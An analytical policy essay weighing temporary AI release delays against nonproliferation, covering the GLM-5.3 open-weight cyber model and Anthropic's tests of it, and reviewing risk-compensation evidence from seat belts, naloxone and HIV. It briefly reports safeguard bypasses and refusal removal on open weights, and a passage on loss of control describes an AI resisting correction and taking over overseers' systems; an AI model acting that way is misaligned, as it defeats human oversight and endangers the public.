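Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues for using a limited delay. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that society isn't ready to stop them. But she doesn't think governments should try to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

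Her argument depends on the difference between two kinds of target. A frontier target covers the most capable systems at any given time. Training these systems takes huge computing clusters, so there are few to watch. A fixed-capability target covers a particular level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. Any given skill keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, so a rule with this kind of target has to cover more people every year. If the cost halves every six months, a rule that starts with training runs costing $100 million has to cover runs costing about $100,000 five years later.

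Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

She also criticises open-source advocates who stop at this point, because the danger would remain if nonproliferation failed. She instead proposes making full use of the adaptation buffer, the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Governments could use it to help infrastructure operators improve their security, plan for recovery from major cyberattacks, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Much of this work doesn't require AI.

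### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

Toner supports extending the buffer with limited delays to wide availability, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She also wants better forecasts, which would start the buffer earlier by letting defenders know sooner what to prepare for.

Suppose experts clearly foresee a capability in January, a leading company builds it in May, and another company publishes an open-weight equivalent in November. The next table shows what three extra months would add, assuming defenders can use the first model from May.

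| Change | Months from forecast to open release | Months defenders have with the model before open release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Open release comes three months later | 13 | 9 |
| Forecast comes three months earlier | 13 | 6 |

A hospital stockpiling masks benefits as much from an earlier forecast as from a later model release, but a browser developer that needs the model to find flaws benefits mainly from the later release. Some kinds of adaptation can therefore gain time from forecasting without any added restriction.

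The first public signs of a capability are often ambiguous, though. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did not settle whether models from later that year gave such help. The warning may have come early, which is safer than coming late, but governments may respond more slowly to the next warning if the danger takes years to appear.

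The buffer has been getting shorter in cybersecurity, where AISI found that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by less in July 2026 than in most of 2025.

Toner admits that the buffer could be too short. If AI creates several new threats within a few years, during economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doubts that society would cope. Even one threat could be too much if infrastructure operators can't change their practices quickly enough. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models better at hacking. In that case, delaying the next release would not help.

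### Keeping capabilities from terrorists indefinitely

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a more lasting restriction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt and Wang are technology executives. The paper's nonproliferation plan has three pillars, all meant to keep malicious actors from using AI for catastrophic attacks. The table below summarises the pillars, based on Toner's account. The last column is a judgement about how each could fail.

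| Pillar | How it works | How attackers could still get the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Track advanced chips so that they don't reach malicious actors | Use a model that needs fewer or older chips |
| Information security | Stop people from stealing the weights of dangerous models | Download an equivalent that another developer has published |
| AI security | Build safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks | Trick the model, or remove the safeguards from an open-weight copy |

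If all three pillars held, society would face fewer attacks from people who couldn't carry them out without AI. It would still need defences against natural outbreaks, hostile governments with their own models, and criminals who can hack without AI. It would also have to cope with any dangerous models that people had downloaded before the plan took effect.

Defences would matter even more if a pillar failed. A hospital that had counted on attackers never having such a model might suddenly face thousands of attackers who had one. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

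Toner objects that a serious attempt at indefinite denial would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. For example, a government can plausibly track clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. But to stop someone from running a dangerous model on eight chips in a basement, it would have to monitor far more people, and it would probably still miss some.

Supporters of denial could reply that partial enforcement would still stop many careless attackers, and that the harm from a biological attack justifies more intrusion than the harm from ordinary crime. Both points are reasonable, but they support restricting particular biological capabilities more than restricting capable models in general. They also don't show how enforcement could keep working as the capability gets cheaper.

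Hendrycks has answered critics of a different part of the plan, in which countries threaten to sabotage rival projects to deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are credible because frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide or protect. That may be true of frontier projects, but it doesn't answer the objection about a fixed capability that someone can eventually run at home. Toner herself finds chip controls more promising for frontier targets.

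The practical disagreement may be smaller than it appears. When Toner questions people who say they support nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two and to expect very fast AI progress. She suspects some talk about terrorists because worrying about losing control of AI sounds less respectable. This makes them seem to support permanent surveillance when they want something closer to her own proposal.

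### Harms that allow no recovery

Compensation can't restore the lives lost in an engineered pandemic, but some adaptation works before or during a disaster and can prevent deaths. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and masks and early detection would halve the deaths. A restriction that halves the chance of attack would save 10,000 expected lives a year without those defences and 5,000 with them. The defences and the restriction are substitutes here, because each reduces the benefit of the other, but the restriction is still very valuable.

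Adaptation and restriction can complement each other if society has to learn from failures. People often discover which defences work only after an attack, and a restriction that keeps early attacks small gives them a chance to improve their defences. If the first attack destroys much of society's capacity to respond, they may not get that chance.

On this argument, loss of control over AI would be an extreme case, because an AI system more capable than its overseers might resist correction, adjust to their defences and take over the systems the overseers need to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is greatest if AI does all AI research and designs its own successors with little human oversight. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, while one of their critics argues that it could take days or weeks. Society could build almost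 no new defences in a few weeks.

Toner's buffer also works less well against loss of control. It relies on a delay between a leading company first developing a capability and malicious users getting it, but loss of control could begin inside the company, before anyone else has the model. Forecasts might still give defenders some warning, but keeping the model off the market wouldn't contain the danger. The relevant restrictions would apply to training the model or to what it can do inside the company.

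Toner excludes this danger from her argument. People have often adapted to technologies that gave criminals more powerful tools, she writes, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes her warning at a Senate hearing that the winner of a US-China AI race would be the AI. Someone can therefore consistently favour both adaptation as a defence against hackers and strict limits on the most advanced AI development.

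How much restriction this justifies depends on how likely such a loss is and how suddenly it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control without drastic policies. Both sides can cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because it began during a developer's own tests, but Hugging Face detected and investigated it. Hugging Face's response is some evidence that people can recover from smaller failures, but little evidence about whether they could recover from one involving a much more capable system.

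### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

In August 2026, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company at first gave access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the weights after evaluating the model with those partners for two weeks. Z.ai used a short version of Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview, but ended by making the weights available to everyone.

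On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which says that withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, and that malicious actors now have access to models with similar abilities. In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques didn't work against the safeguarded Claude models it tested.

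Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a test involving flaws in Google Chrome's V8 engine, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In a separate session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

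Anthropic also gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws. The model built an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Installing updates faster would help against this kind of attack, but wouldn't stop attacks that use flaws the browser's developers don't know about.

CAISI provides some independent support. Fasano and colleagues report that it judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview overall is less certain. The two models were released about four months apart, but Epoch AI's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 further than that behind the closed frontier in cyber skills. Skilled researchers also ran Anthropic's tests in isolated environments, so the results don't show how well a novice could use the model against a defended network.

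Stronger refusals would have given only limited protection once the weights were public. According to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers made a version with weaker refusals that could still do most normal tasks. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions a recent study in which no current method of protecting open models withstood every attempt at tampering. Developers can also leave harmful material out of the training data, but this may work better for biology than for software, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge to find a flaw.

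### Replies from supporters of open models

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 "lent both sides credibility". Supporters of restriction can point out that even an open-weight developer thought its model too risky to publish immediately, and supporters of open models that Z.ai involved security partners and then gave all defenders a model they could run themselves. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3 can also help people secure their systems.

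According to *Media Monitor*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming concentrated. Better safeguards on hosted models would not answer that argument, because a few companies would still decide who can use those models.

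People can be cautious about open weights without supporting a ban, and Anthropic has said it does not support one. Many experts prefer staged release, so the argument is partly about how long each stage should last and what evidence should end it. Two weeks may be enough to discover serious flaws, but Landolt and colleagues' model allows nine weeks just for users to install a finished patch.

Both sides have commercial interests here, as they did over the July letter on open weights. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public and released models of its own days after calling for a slower pace. Z.ai benefits from publicity for its model's abilities. These interests are a reason to prefer tests by governments and independent researchers, but they don't show that either side's argument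 is wrong.

### Slowing the frontier

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes a broader kind of restriction, with outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Slowing frontier development would delay a dangerous capability for everyone, whereas withholding a finished model mainly affects who has it first.

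An extra year or two could make a large difference to defences that involve regulation or new equipment. But if only one company slows down, defenders could have less time with a model that attackers lack. For example, if a leading company builds a capability in January and another company releases an equivalent open-weight model in July, defenders get a six-month head start if the leader shares its model with them immediately. If the leader delays by a year and the other company doesn't, the open-weight model comes out first and defenders get no head start.

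If both companies wait a year, defenders keep the six months and gain a year of warning. The result could also be better if the second company depends on copying the leader's outputs, because the leader's pause would then slow both. The case for pacing therefore depends more on coordination than the case for defender-first access does. One company can give defenders early access without anyone else's agreement, though it can't control how long the advantage lasts.

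### Whether defenders use the time

All these arguments for a temporary limit depend on somebody using the time it provides. The clearest example of people doing so is Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders, including Mozilla. The release gave them a tool and a reason to hurry, since they knew that similar models would follow.

Much of the work was still unfinished when GLM-5.3's weights became public. More than two months later, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch, and attackers can now use a capable model to search the same software. Anthropic's restriction gave developers more time, but Mozilla could use that time much better than volunteer maintainers could.

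Biology is a less encouraging example. In 2025 Toner recommended expanding measures such as DNA screening because she thought the buffer had begun. The same year, the US government withdrew its screening requirement for federally funded buyers, and it took more than a year to announce a replacement. In the meantime, several AI companies kept safeguards against biological misuse on their models. Their restrictions may have reduced the danger, but they didn't lead the government to finish the defence.

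Restriction might make this neglect worse. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert political attention and money from improving cyber infrastructure. That seems plausible for a government with a small budget and few specialists, though the warning is about a risk, not a measured loss of spending. In Project Glasswing, however, restriction brought money to defenders, because Anthropic paid for much of their access.

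Neglecting adaptation can also lead to more restriction later. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments must invest heavily in resilience now or they will end up taking harsher and less effective measures, including nonproliferation. Someone who dislikes lasting restrictions therefore has a reason to want governments to use a temporary one to build resilience. If hospitals and maintainers are no better prepared when a six-month limit ends, officials will face the same danger and the same pressure to extend the limit.

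## Whether protection encourages risk: evidence from roads, drugs and sexual health

Better protection can lead people to take more risk. A driver with good brakes may go faster, and a drug user with an antidote nearby may take a larger dose. If people respond strongly enough, a defence prevents much less harm than its designers expected, and a government that relaxed a restriction because of it would be relying on more protection than it has. The earlier test for substitutes assumes that behaviour stays the same, so it misses this effect.

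Road-safety researchers use the term risk compensation for the idea that people take more risks when they are better protected. In the words of Hedlund, who reviewed the idea in a lecture on injury prevention, people "use up" the additional safety. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, distinguishes it from the moral hazard that insurance can create. A driver who speeds because a seat belt makes a crash less deadly is compensating, since the driver bears most of the remaining danger. With moral hazard, an insurer or someone else bears part of the loss.

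The same act can involve both moral hazard and risk compensation. Speeding, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Writers don't always distinguish the terms. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) apply "moral hazard" to drug users who take more risk when an overdose is less likely to kill them, although this behavior is mainly risk compensation.

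### Measuring the offset

To measure compensation, researchers first estimate what a safety measure would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour. Science Serving Society gives the example of a redesigned guardrail that engineers expect to cut a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10 percent. The offset is the share of this expected gain that people lose by behaving differently.

Suppose an activity causes 100 units of harm and a new measure halves the harm from each risky act.

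| Change in risky acts | Harm remaining | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% |
| Up by a fifth | 60 | 20% |
| Doubled | 100 | 100% |
| Tripled | 150 | 200% |

People take more risks in each of the last three rows, but the measure does more harm than good only in the last. Evidence that some people take more risks when protected is therefore not enough to show that protection does more harm than good.

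For the same increase in risky acts, the offset is also larger when the protection is weaker. If a measure cuts the harm per act by a share s, and people multiply their risky acts by k, the offset is (1 − s)(k − 1)/s. When risky acts rise by 20 percent, a measure that cuts the harm per act by 90 percent loses about 2 percent of its expected benefit. One that cuts it by 10 percent loses 180 percent, so total harm rises.

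A safety measure can still benefit the person it protects even if riskier behaviour cancels out all the added safety. In a model by Dulisse that Vrolix describes, a driver gives up some of the new safety for something else, such as a shorter journey. This leaves the driver better off, but pedestrians get none of that benefit.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have several safety features, which Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists as seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers would respond with more of what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and carelessness, because a crash was less likely to kill them. His theory predicts the direction of this response but not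 its size.

Peltzman used accident rates from before the rules to project what would have happened without them, then compared the projection with the actual figures up to 1972. He concluded that the rules had not changed the death rate, which amounts to an offset of about 100 percent. He also concluded that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that crashes that damaged property had become more common. His monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman 1975), makes the milder claim that the evidence is broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

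Peltzman's result depends on his projection of how many people would have died without the rules. If that projection was too low, it would have hidden lives that the rules saved. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, points out that several other researchers had found substantial reductions in deaths among car occupants.

*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) avoided the projection by comparing vehicles. Using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, Robertson found that cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Robertson controlled for vehicle age and type, but people who buy different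 cars may drive differently.

Crandall and Graham returned to national trends in 1984, using data up to 1981 and adding controls such as lorry traffic and car weight. According to Vrolix, they found some sign that the rules had increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase was much too small to offset the lives saved inside cars.

### A target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a bolder claim than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. On this theory, a safety measure that doesn't change the accepted level has practically no lasting benefit, because people offset it by taking more risk. Wilde therefore favoured measures that lower the risk people are willing to accept, such as rewards for drivers who avoid crashes.

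The standard example in favour of the theory comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their previous levels within about a year. Drivers presumably took more care when the roads felt dangerous and less as they got used to the change. That shows that perceived danger affects driving, but not that every driver has a fixed target. Critics quoted by Vrolix also object that Wilde didn't explain how people set their targets or how researchers could measure them.

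The theory is also hard to test because the result depends on how accidents are counted. The entry on risk homeostasis in the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) argues that measures that don't change people's target level of risk have only a marginal effect on accidents per hour of activity, but accepts that some may reduce accidents per unit of output. If a better road lets people drive 20 percent faster with the same number of deaths per hour, deaths per mile fall by about 17 percent. A road engineer could call that a success while Wilde's supporters, counting by the hour, could see no change.

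### Seat belt laws

Seat belts are a good test of whether protection encourages risk, because they protect only the people in the car. If belts encourage careless driving, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise as belt use increases.

Several early studies found that protection encouraged risk. Harvey and Durbin, whose work Vrolix summarises, compared monthly casualties before and after Britain began requiring drivers to wear seat belts in January 1983. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause, because one law in one country gives no way to rule out the effects of other changes at the same time.

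Evans and Graham looked at all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987 and found that seat belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8 percent. In states where police could fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for another offence, deaths rose by 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. Far more people died inside cars than outside them, so most of the benefit remained even if the rise was real. At later US levels of about 35,000 deaths a year among occupants and 5,000 among others, an 8 percent fall in occupant deaths would mean 2,800 fewer deaths, and a 10 percent rise in the others would mean 500 more.

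Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), doubted that wearing seat belts makes people drive less carefully. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't cause careless driving. Earlier studies that compared the two had this problem. Cohen and Einav used records of belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997, but looked only at the changes that followed from new laws. They found that greater belt use clearly reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people.

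They also found that belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with an official figure of 5,536. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and probably crash less often in the first place, so many of the drivers the law protected may have been those who needed it least. The official estimate may also have been too high. Riskier driving by belted drivers is a less likely explanation, because it should also have raised deaths outside cars.

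The results have held up fairly well. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced them and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths per mile by 5 to 9 percent, and the reduction was still about 8 percent four or more years later. This is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory, because drivers would have had to raise their average speed by about 9 percent to keep deaths per hour constant.

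Anderson and colleagues' main results show no increase in deaths outside cars. A few of their alternative calculations do show an increase, mostly those that give more weight to more populous states, so a small offset is possible.

ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused to wear a seat belt put one on at the experimenter's request. They drove faster than they had without it, followed other cars more closely and braked later. The result deserves some weight because these are the people a seat belt law has to reach. But they had only just put the belt on, and drivers may stop noticing it after a few weeks.

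### Naloxone and opioid overdoses

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if somebody gives it in time. In the 2010s, US states made it easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it to a drug user's friends and family without an individual prescription. Some legislators worried that drug users would take more risks if they had naloxone at hand.

Doleac and Mukherjee estimated the effects of naloxone access laws by using differences in when states adopted them. In their 2018 working paper, they found that the laws led to 15 percent more opioid-related emergency visits and 30 percent more opioid-related theft in cities, with no change in deaths on average but a 14 percent rise in the Midwest. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), keeps the findings on emergency visits and theft and reports "no net measurable reduction"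 in deaths. They also write in it that naloxone has a clear and important role in reducing harm.

Emergency visits can rise without anyone taking more risks. Suppose 1,000 people overdose in a year, 100 of them would die, and naloxone saves 50. If each of those 50 people overdoses once more, overdoses rise by 5 percent even though everyone behaves as before. Friends with naloxone may also be more willing to call for help, which would increase visits without any increase in overdoses. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't separate riskier use from the survival of people who would have died.

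Rees and colleagues reached a very different result in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, which associates the laws with 9 to 11 percent fewer opioid deaths from 1999 to 2014. Doleac and Mukherjee say the results differ because their own study used monthly local data, more controls for other opioid policies and an extra year of data. The extra year matters because most states adopted the laws in 2014 or later.

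Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, offer another explanation. Until early 2016, naloxone from a pharmacy was usually an injection that took some training to use. Laws passed before then increased dispensing by only 1.41 prescriptions per 100,000 residents. After Narcan, a simple nasal spray, went on sale, dispensing in the same states rose by a further 9.20 per 100,000. Deaths from opioids other than fentanyl and similar synthetic drugs fell only after the spray arrived. More people also entered treatment.

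If Peet and colleagues are right, the finding of "no reduction in deaths" may be weak evidence about behaviour in the early years. Any offset from riskier behaviour is a share of the deaths the law was expected to prevent, and a law that gets naloxone to few people would prevent almost none. This explanation has gaps. Pharmacy records miss the free kits that community groups hand out, and in Baltimore alone these rose from about 500 a year to 9,339 in 2016. The result on deaths excludes fentanyl, which has been central to the recent epidemic. A lack of naloxone also does not explain why theft would rise.

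Studies of individual users have found little increase in risk-taking. Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, followed 189 people in Melbourne who injected drugs. Participants injected 9 percent less often after training, after adjustment for changes in housing, income and treatment. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 31 percent less to 20 percent more, so a modest increase is possible. But even if injections rose by 20 percent, a measure that halved the harm per injection would keep four-fifths of its benefit.

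Colledge-Frisby and colleagues also summarise a review by Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, which included five studies of heroin use after people received naloxone. None found an increase, though few had controlled for other differences. All this evidence concerns people who already used drugs, so it can't show whether naloxone makes someone more willing to start. A comparison of whole states could show that.

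### HIV treatment and prevention

People who risk catching a sexually transmitted infection may also pass it to others. Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006), cited by Doleac and Mukherjee, found that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners and contributed to a large rise in new infections. Chan, Hamilton and Papageorge later modelled the choices of men with and without HIV, and found that both groups took more sexual risks as the consequences of infection became less severe.

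The first result probably includes more than a change in attitude to risk. People who were seriously ill recovered, lived longer and could have relationships again. The same survival effect complicates the naloxone studies. Few people would call it a failure of treatment, though it still matters to the patients' partners.

Whether having more partners leads to more infections depends on how much treatment reduces a patient's infectiousness. If treatment cuts the chance of infecting each partner by 30 percent, patients who double their number of partners cause 140 infections where they would have caused 100, but if it cuts the chance by 90 percent, they cause only 20. Modern treatment that fully suppresses the virus prevents sexual transmission, so the 2006 finding is a poor guide to how treatment affects infections now.

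HIV-negative people can also take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) drugs before sex to avoid infection. Circumcision gives men partial protection, and syringe exchanges protect people who inject drugs by replacing used needles. Each reduces one harm and leaves others unchanged. The invented figures below show how this can confuse a debate. Every outcome starts at 100 and changes in proportion to the number of risky acts.

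| Measure and response | Risky acts | HIV among those protected | A harm the measure doesn't reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrEP cuts HIV risk per act by 90%; acts double | 200 | 20 | Syphilis: 200 |
| Clean needles halve HIV risk per injection; injections rise by a fifth | 120 | 60 | Overdoses: 120 |
| Circumcision halves a man's HIV risk per act; acts rise by a fifth | 120 | 60 | Women's risk from men who have HIV: 120 |

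Someone could truthfully report from the first row that PrEP doubled risky sex, that it doubled syphilis, or that it prevented four-fifths of HIV infections. Judging the measure as a whole requires deciding how much each outcome matters. Doctors can usually cure syphilis with antibiotics, so preventing HIV may justify a rise in cases. The second row would be a much harder choice because an overdose can kill, although giving out naloxone with the needles could prevent some deaths.

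### Why trials and natural experiments disagree

In a placebo-controlled trial of a drug like PrEP, participants don't know whether they are taking the real drug, so they have little reason to feel protected. Researchers also usually give everyone condoms and advice. Such a trial is a good way to learn what the drug does when behaviour stays the same, but it provides little evidence about whether people take more risks once they know the drug works.

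People know whether they have been circumcised or given a naloxone kit, so a trial of either can record whether they change their behaviour in response. But a trial may miss effects that appear only when a whole community has the protection. Drug users may change their habits because their friends carry naloxone, and people who would never have joined a trial may start taking risks.

A natural experiment, such as a comparison of states that changed a law at different times, includes these wider effects, but also everything else that follows from the law or happens at the same time. This is a serious problem with opioids because deaths were rising so quickly. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* gives US totals of 33,091 in 2015 and 80,411 in 2021. A small mismatch between the states could hide a real benefit or create a false one.

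Poor uptake can also look like compensation. Suppose a trial finds that a drug halves infections. After its release, only half the people at risk take it, and those who do increase their risky acts by a fifth. Infections fall from 100 to 80, which is 60 percent less than the fall of 50 that the trial seemed to promise. But at that level of uptake the expected fall was only 25, so riskier behaviour removed just a fifth of the expected gain. The better response to most of the shortfall would be to get the drug to more people.

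*Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration*, a study from Pittsburgh, found that a programme can hand out more naloxone kits without reversing more overdoses when the kits go to people who are unlikely to witness an overdose.

### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund asked when people compensate for a safety measure, rather than whether they do in general. Vrolix sets out his four conditions. People must notice the measure, it must affect them physically or in how safe they feel, and they must have a motive and the freedom to behave differently. Compensation is unlikely if any of these is missing.

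The table applies the conditions to measures from this section. The entries are judgements.

| Measure | Do people notice it? | Does it affect how they act or feel? | Is there a motive to take more risk? | Are they free to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | Yes | Yes, on a slippery road | Yes, a faster journey | Largely |
| Airbags | Rarely | Hardly, until a crash | Yes, a faster journey | Largely |
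| Seat belts | Yes, at first | Less as they become a habit | Yes, a faster journey | Largely |
| Take-home naloxone | Yes | Perhaps, if a friend is there to give it | Weak for many users | Partly, depending on money and supply |
| HIV treatment | Yes | Yes, through better health | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows match a pattern in the road studies. Vrolix reports several studies in which drivers compensated more for features that prevent crashes, such as antilock brakes, than for features that reduce injuries, such as airbags. Drivers get feedback from the brakes in ordinary driving but learn what an airbag does only in a crash.

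Naloxone gives users less reason to take risks than one might expect, because it brings on sudden withdrawal. In interviews for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people who had been through it said they would go to great lengths to avoid it again. All the participants denied that having naloxone available made them take more drugs, though some thought it might affect others that way. Their denials are weak evidence alone, since people may not want to admit this to a researcher, but they fit the Melbourne study, which found little or no change.

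The last condition is the easiest for a government to control. A speed camera stops drivers from using better brakes to drive faster, even if they still want to, so they keep more of the safety that the brakes provide. In that case, limiting behaviour makes the protective measure more effective.

### How people respond to prohibition

Restriction changes behaviour as well. If the authorities make prescription opioids harder to get, some users stop and others buy heroin or fentanyl without knowing how strong it is. Suppose 1,000 people misuse prescription tablets and 1 percent of them die each year. A crackdown leads 600 to stop, and the other 400 switch to a street supply that kills 4 percent a year. The number of users falls by 60 percent, but annual deaths rise from 10 to 16. At these rates, the crackdown saves lives that year only if fewer than a quarter of the original users switch.

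According to Peet and colleagues, research suggests that efforts to restrict the supply of opioids have often made the growth in overdoses worse. Doleac and Mukherjee cite two more favourable studies. In one, a sudden heroin shortage in Australia raised the price and reduced consumption among existing users for a long time. In the other, programmes that track opioid prescriptions reduced overdose deaths but left some patients in pain. The result seems to depend on what else users can buy. A shortage can also do harm at first and good later, if fewer people start using the drug.

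Fear of arrest may lead people to use drugs alone, where nobody can give them naloxone, or to delay calling an ambulance. Many US states responded with Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who call for help from prosecution for possession. Supervised consumption sites go further by having staff present when people take drugs. Decriminalising possession removes the fear more generally, but it may also make drug use more attractive, so its effect on deaths depends on both.

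These drawbacks have to count against a restriction, just as added risk-taking counts against a protection. A fair comparison would use what each measure achieves after people have adjusted to it, instead of comparing a strictly obeyed ban with a badly used antidote, or the reverse.

### When developers choose the risk and strangers bear it

The method for measuring risk compensation transfers well to AI. Someone who claims that better defences encourage riskier releases should first estimate how much harm the defences would prevent if releases stayed the same, check that the defences reached the people who needed them, and count releases separately from the harm they cause. The arithmetic of weak and strong protection also applies, so riskier releases could cancel out a defence that stops 10 percent of attacks much more easily than one that stops 90 percent.

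Estimates from roads of how much protection encourages risk don't apply to AI developers. A driver who goes too fast may die, which limits how much extra risk most drivers will take. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model usually loses much less than the people its users attack, so this limit is weaker or absent.

Developers won't necessarily compensate more than drivers do. Peltzman's drivers took more risks because crashes had become less dangerous to them. Suppose an AI release has an expected loss of 100 and better defences halve it. A developer that had to pay the whole loss would save 50, and might well release more freely. One that pays only 5 percent would save 2.5, so the defences barely change its incentives. That developer was probably already taking too much risk before the defences improved. Its behaviour could still change for other reasons, such as regulators or the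 public relaxing because attacks did less damage.

The seat belt studies are also not a close comparison, because a belt protects the driver who creates the risk, while patching a hospital's network protects a possible victim. A closer test would be to give pedestrians some kind of armour and see whether drivers took less care around them, but none of the studies described here tested anything like that. Hedlund's conditions suggest that the result would depend on whether drivers noticed the armour and whether they had been slowing down to protect the pedestrians.

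Car insurance may be a closer parallel to some AI policies, because it reduces what the person who causes the harm has to pay. Doleac and Mukherjee contrast the small effect of seat belts on driving with a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia, which found that car insurance caused a large increase in traffic deaths. If the parallel holds, the flat-rate compensation fund discussed earlier would be more likely than public money for patches to encourage careless releases.

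The studies of roads and drugs average over thousands or millions of people, so a few reckless drivers hardly affect the result. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and any one of them can publish weights that nobody can recall. Even if better defences did not lead most developers to take more risks, a single developer that did take more could cause most of the harm.

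## Whether defences lead AI developers and governments to loosen limits

Better defences could weaken limits on AI in three ways. A developer might release models more freely because it expects others to absorb or repair the harm (moral hazard). A government might treat its spending on defences as a reason not to regulate. Competing developers might respond to safety gains by developing AI faster, much as some drivers speed up when they have better brakes.

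Each route needs its own evidence. The entries in this table are judgements.

| Route | Evidence that would support it | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A developer relies on others to absorb the harm | It takes more risk after defences improve, especially if it pays little of the loss | Its own safeguards improved; a rival released a similar model |
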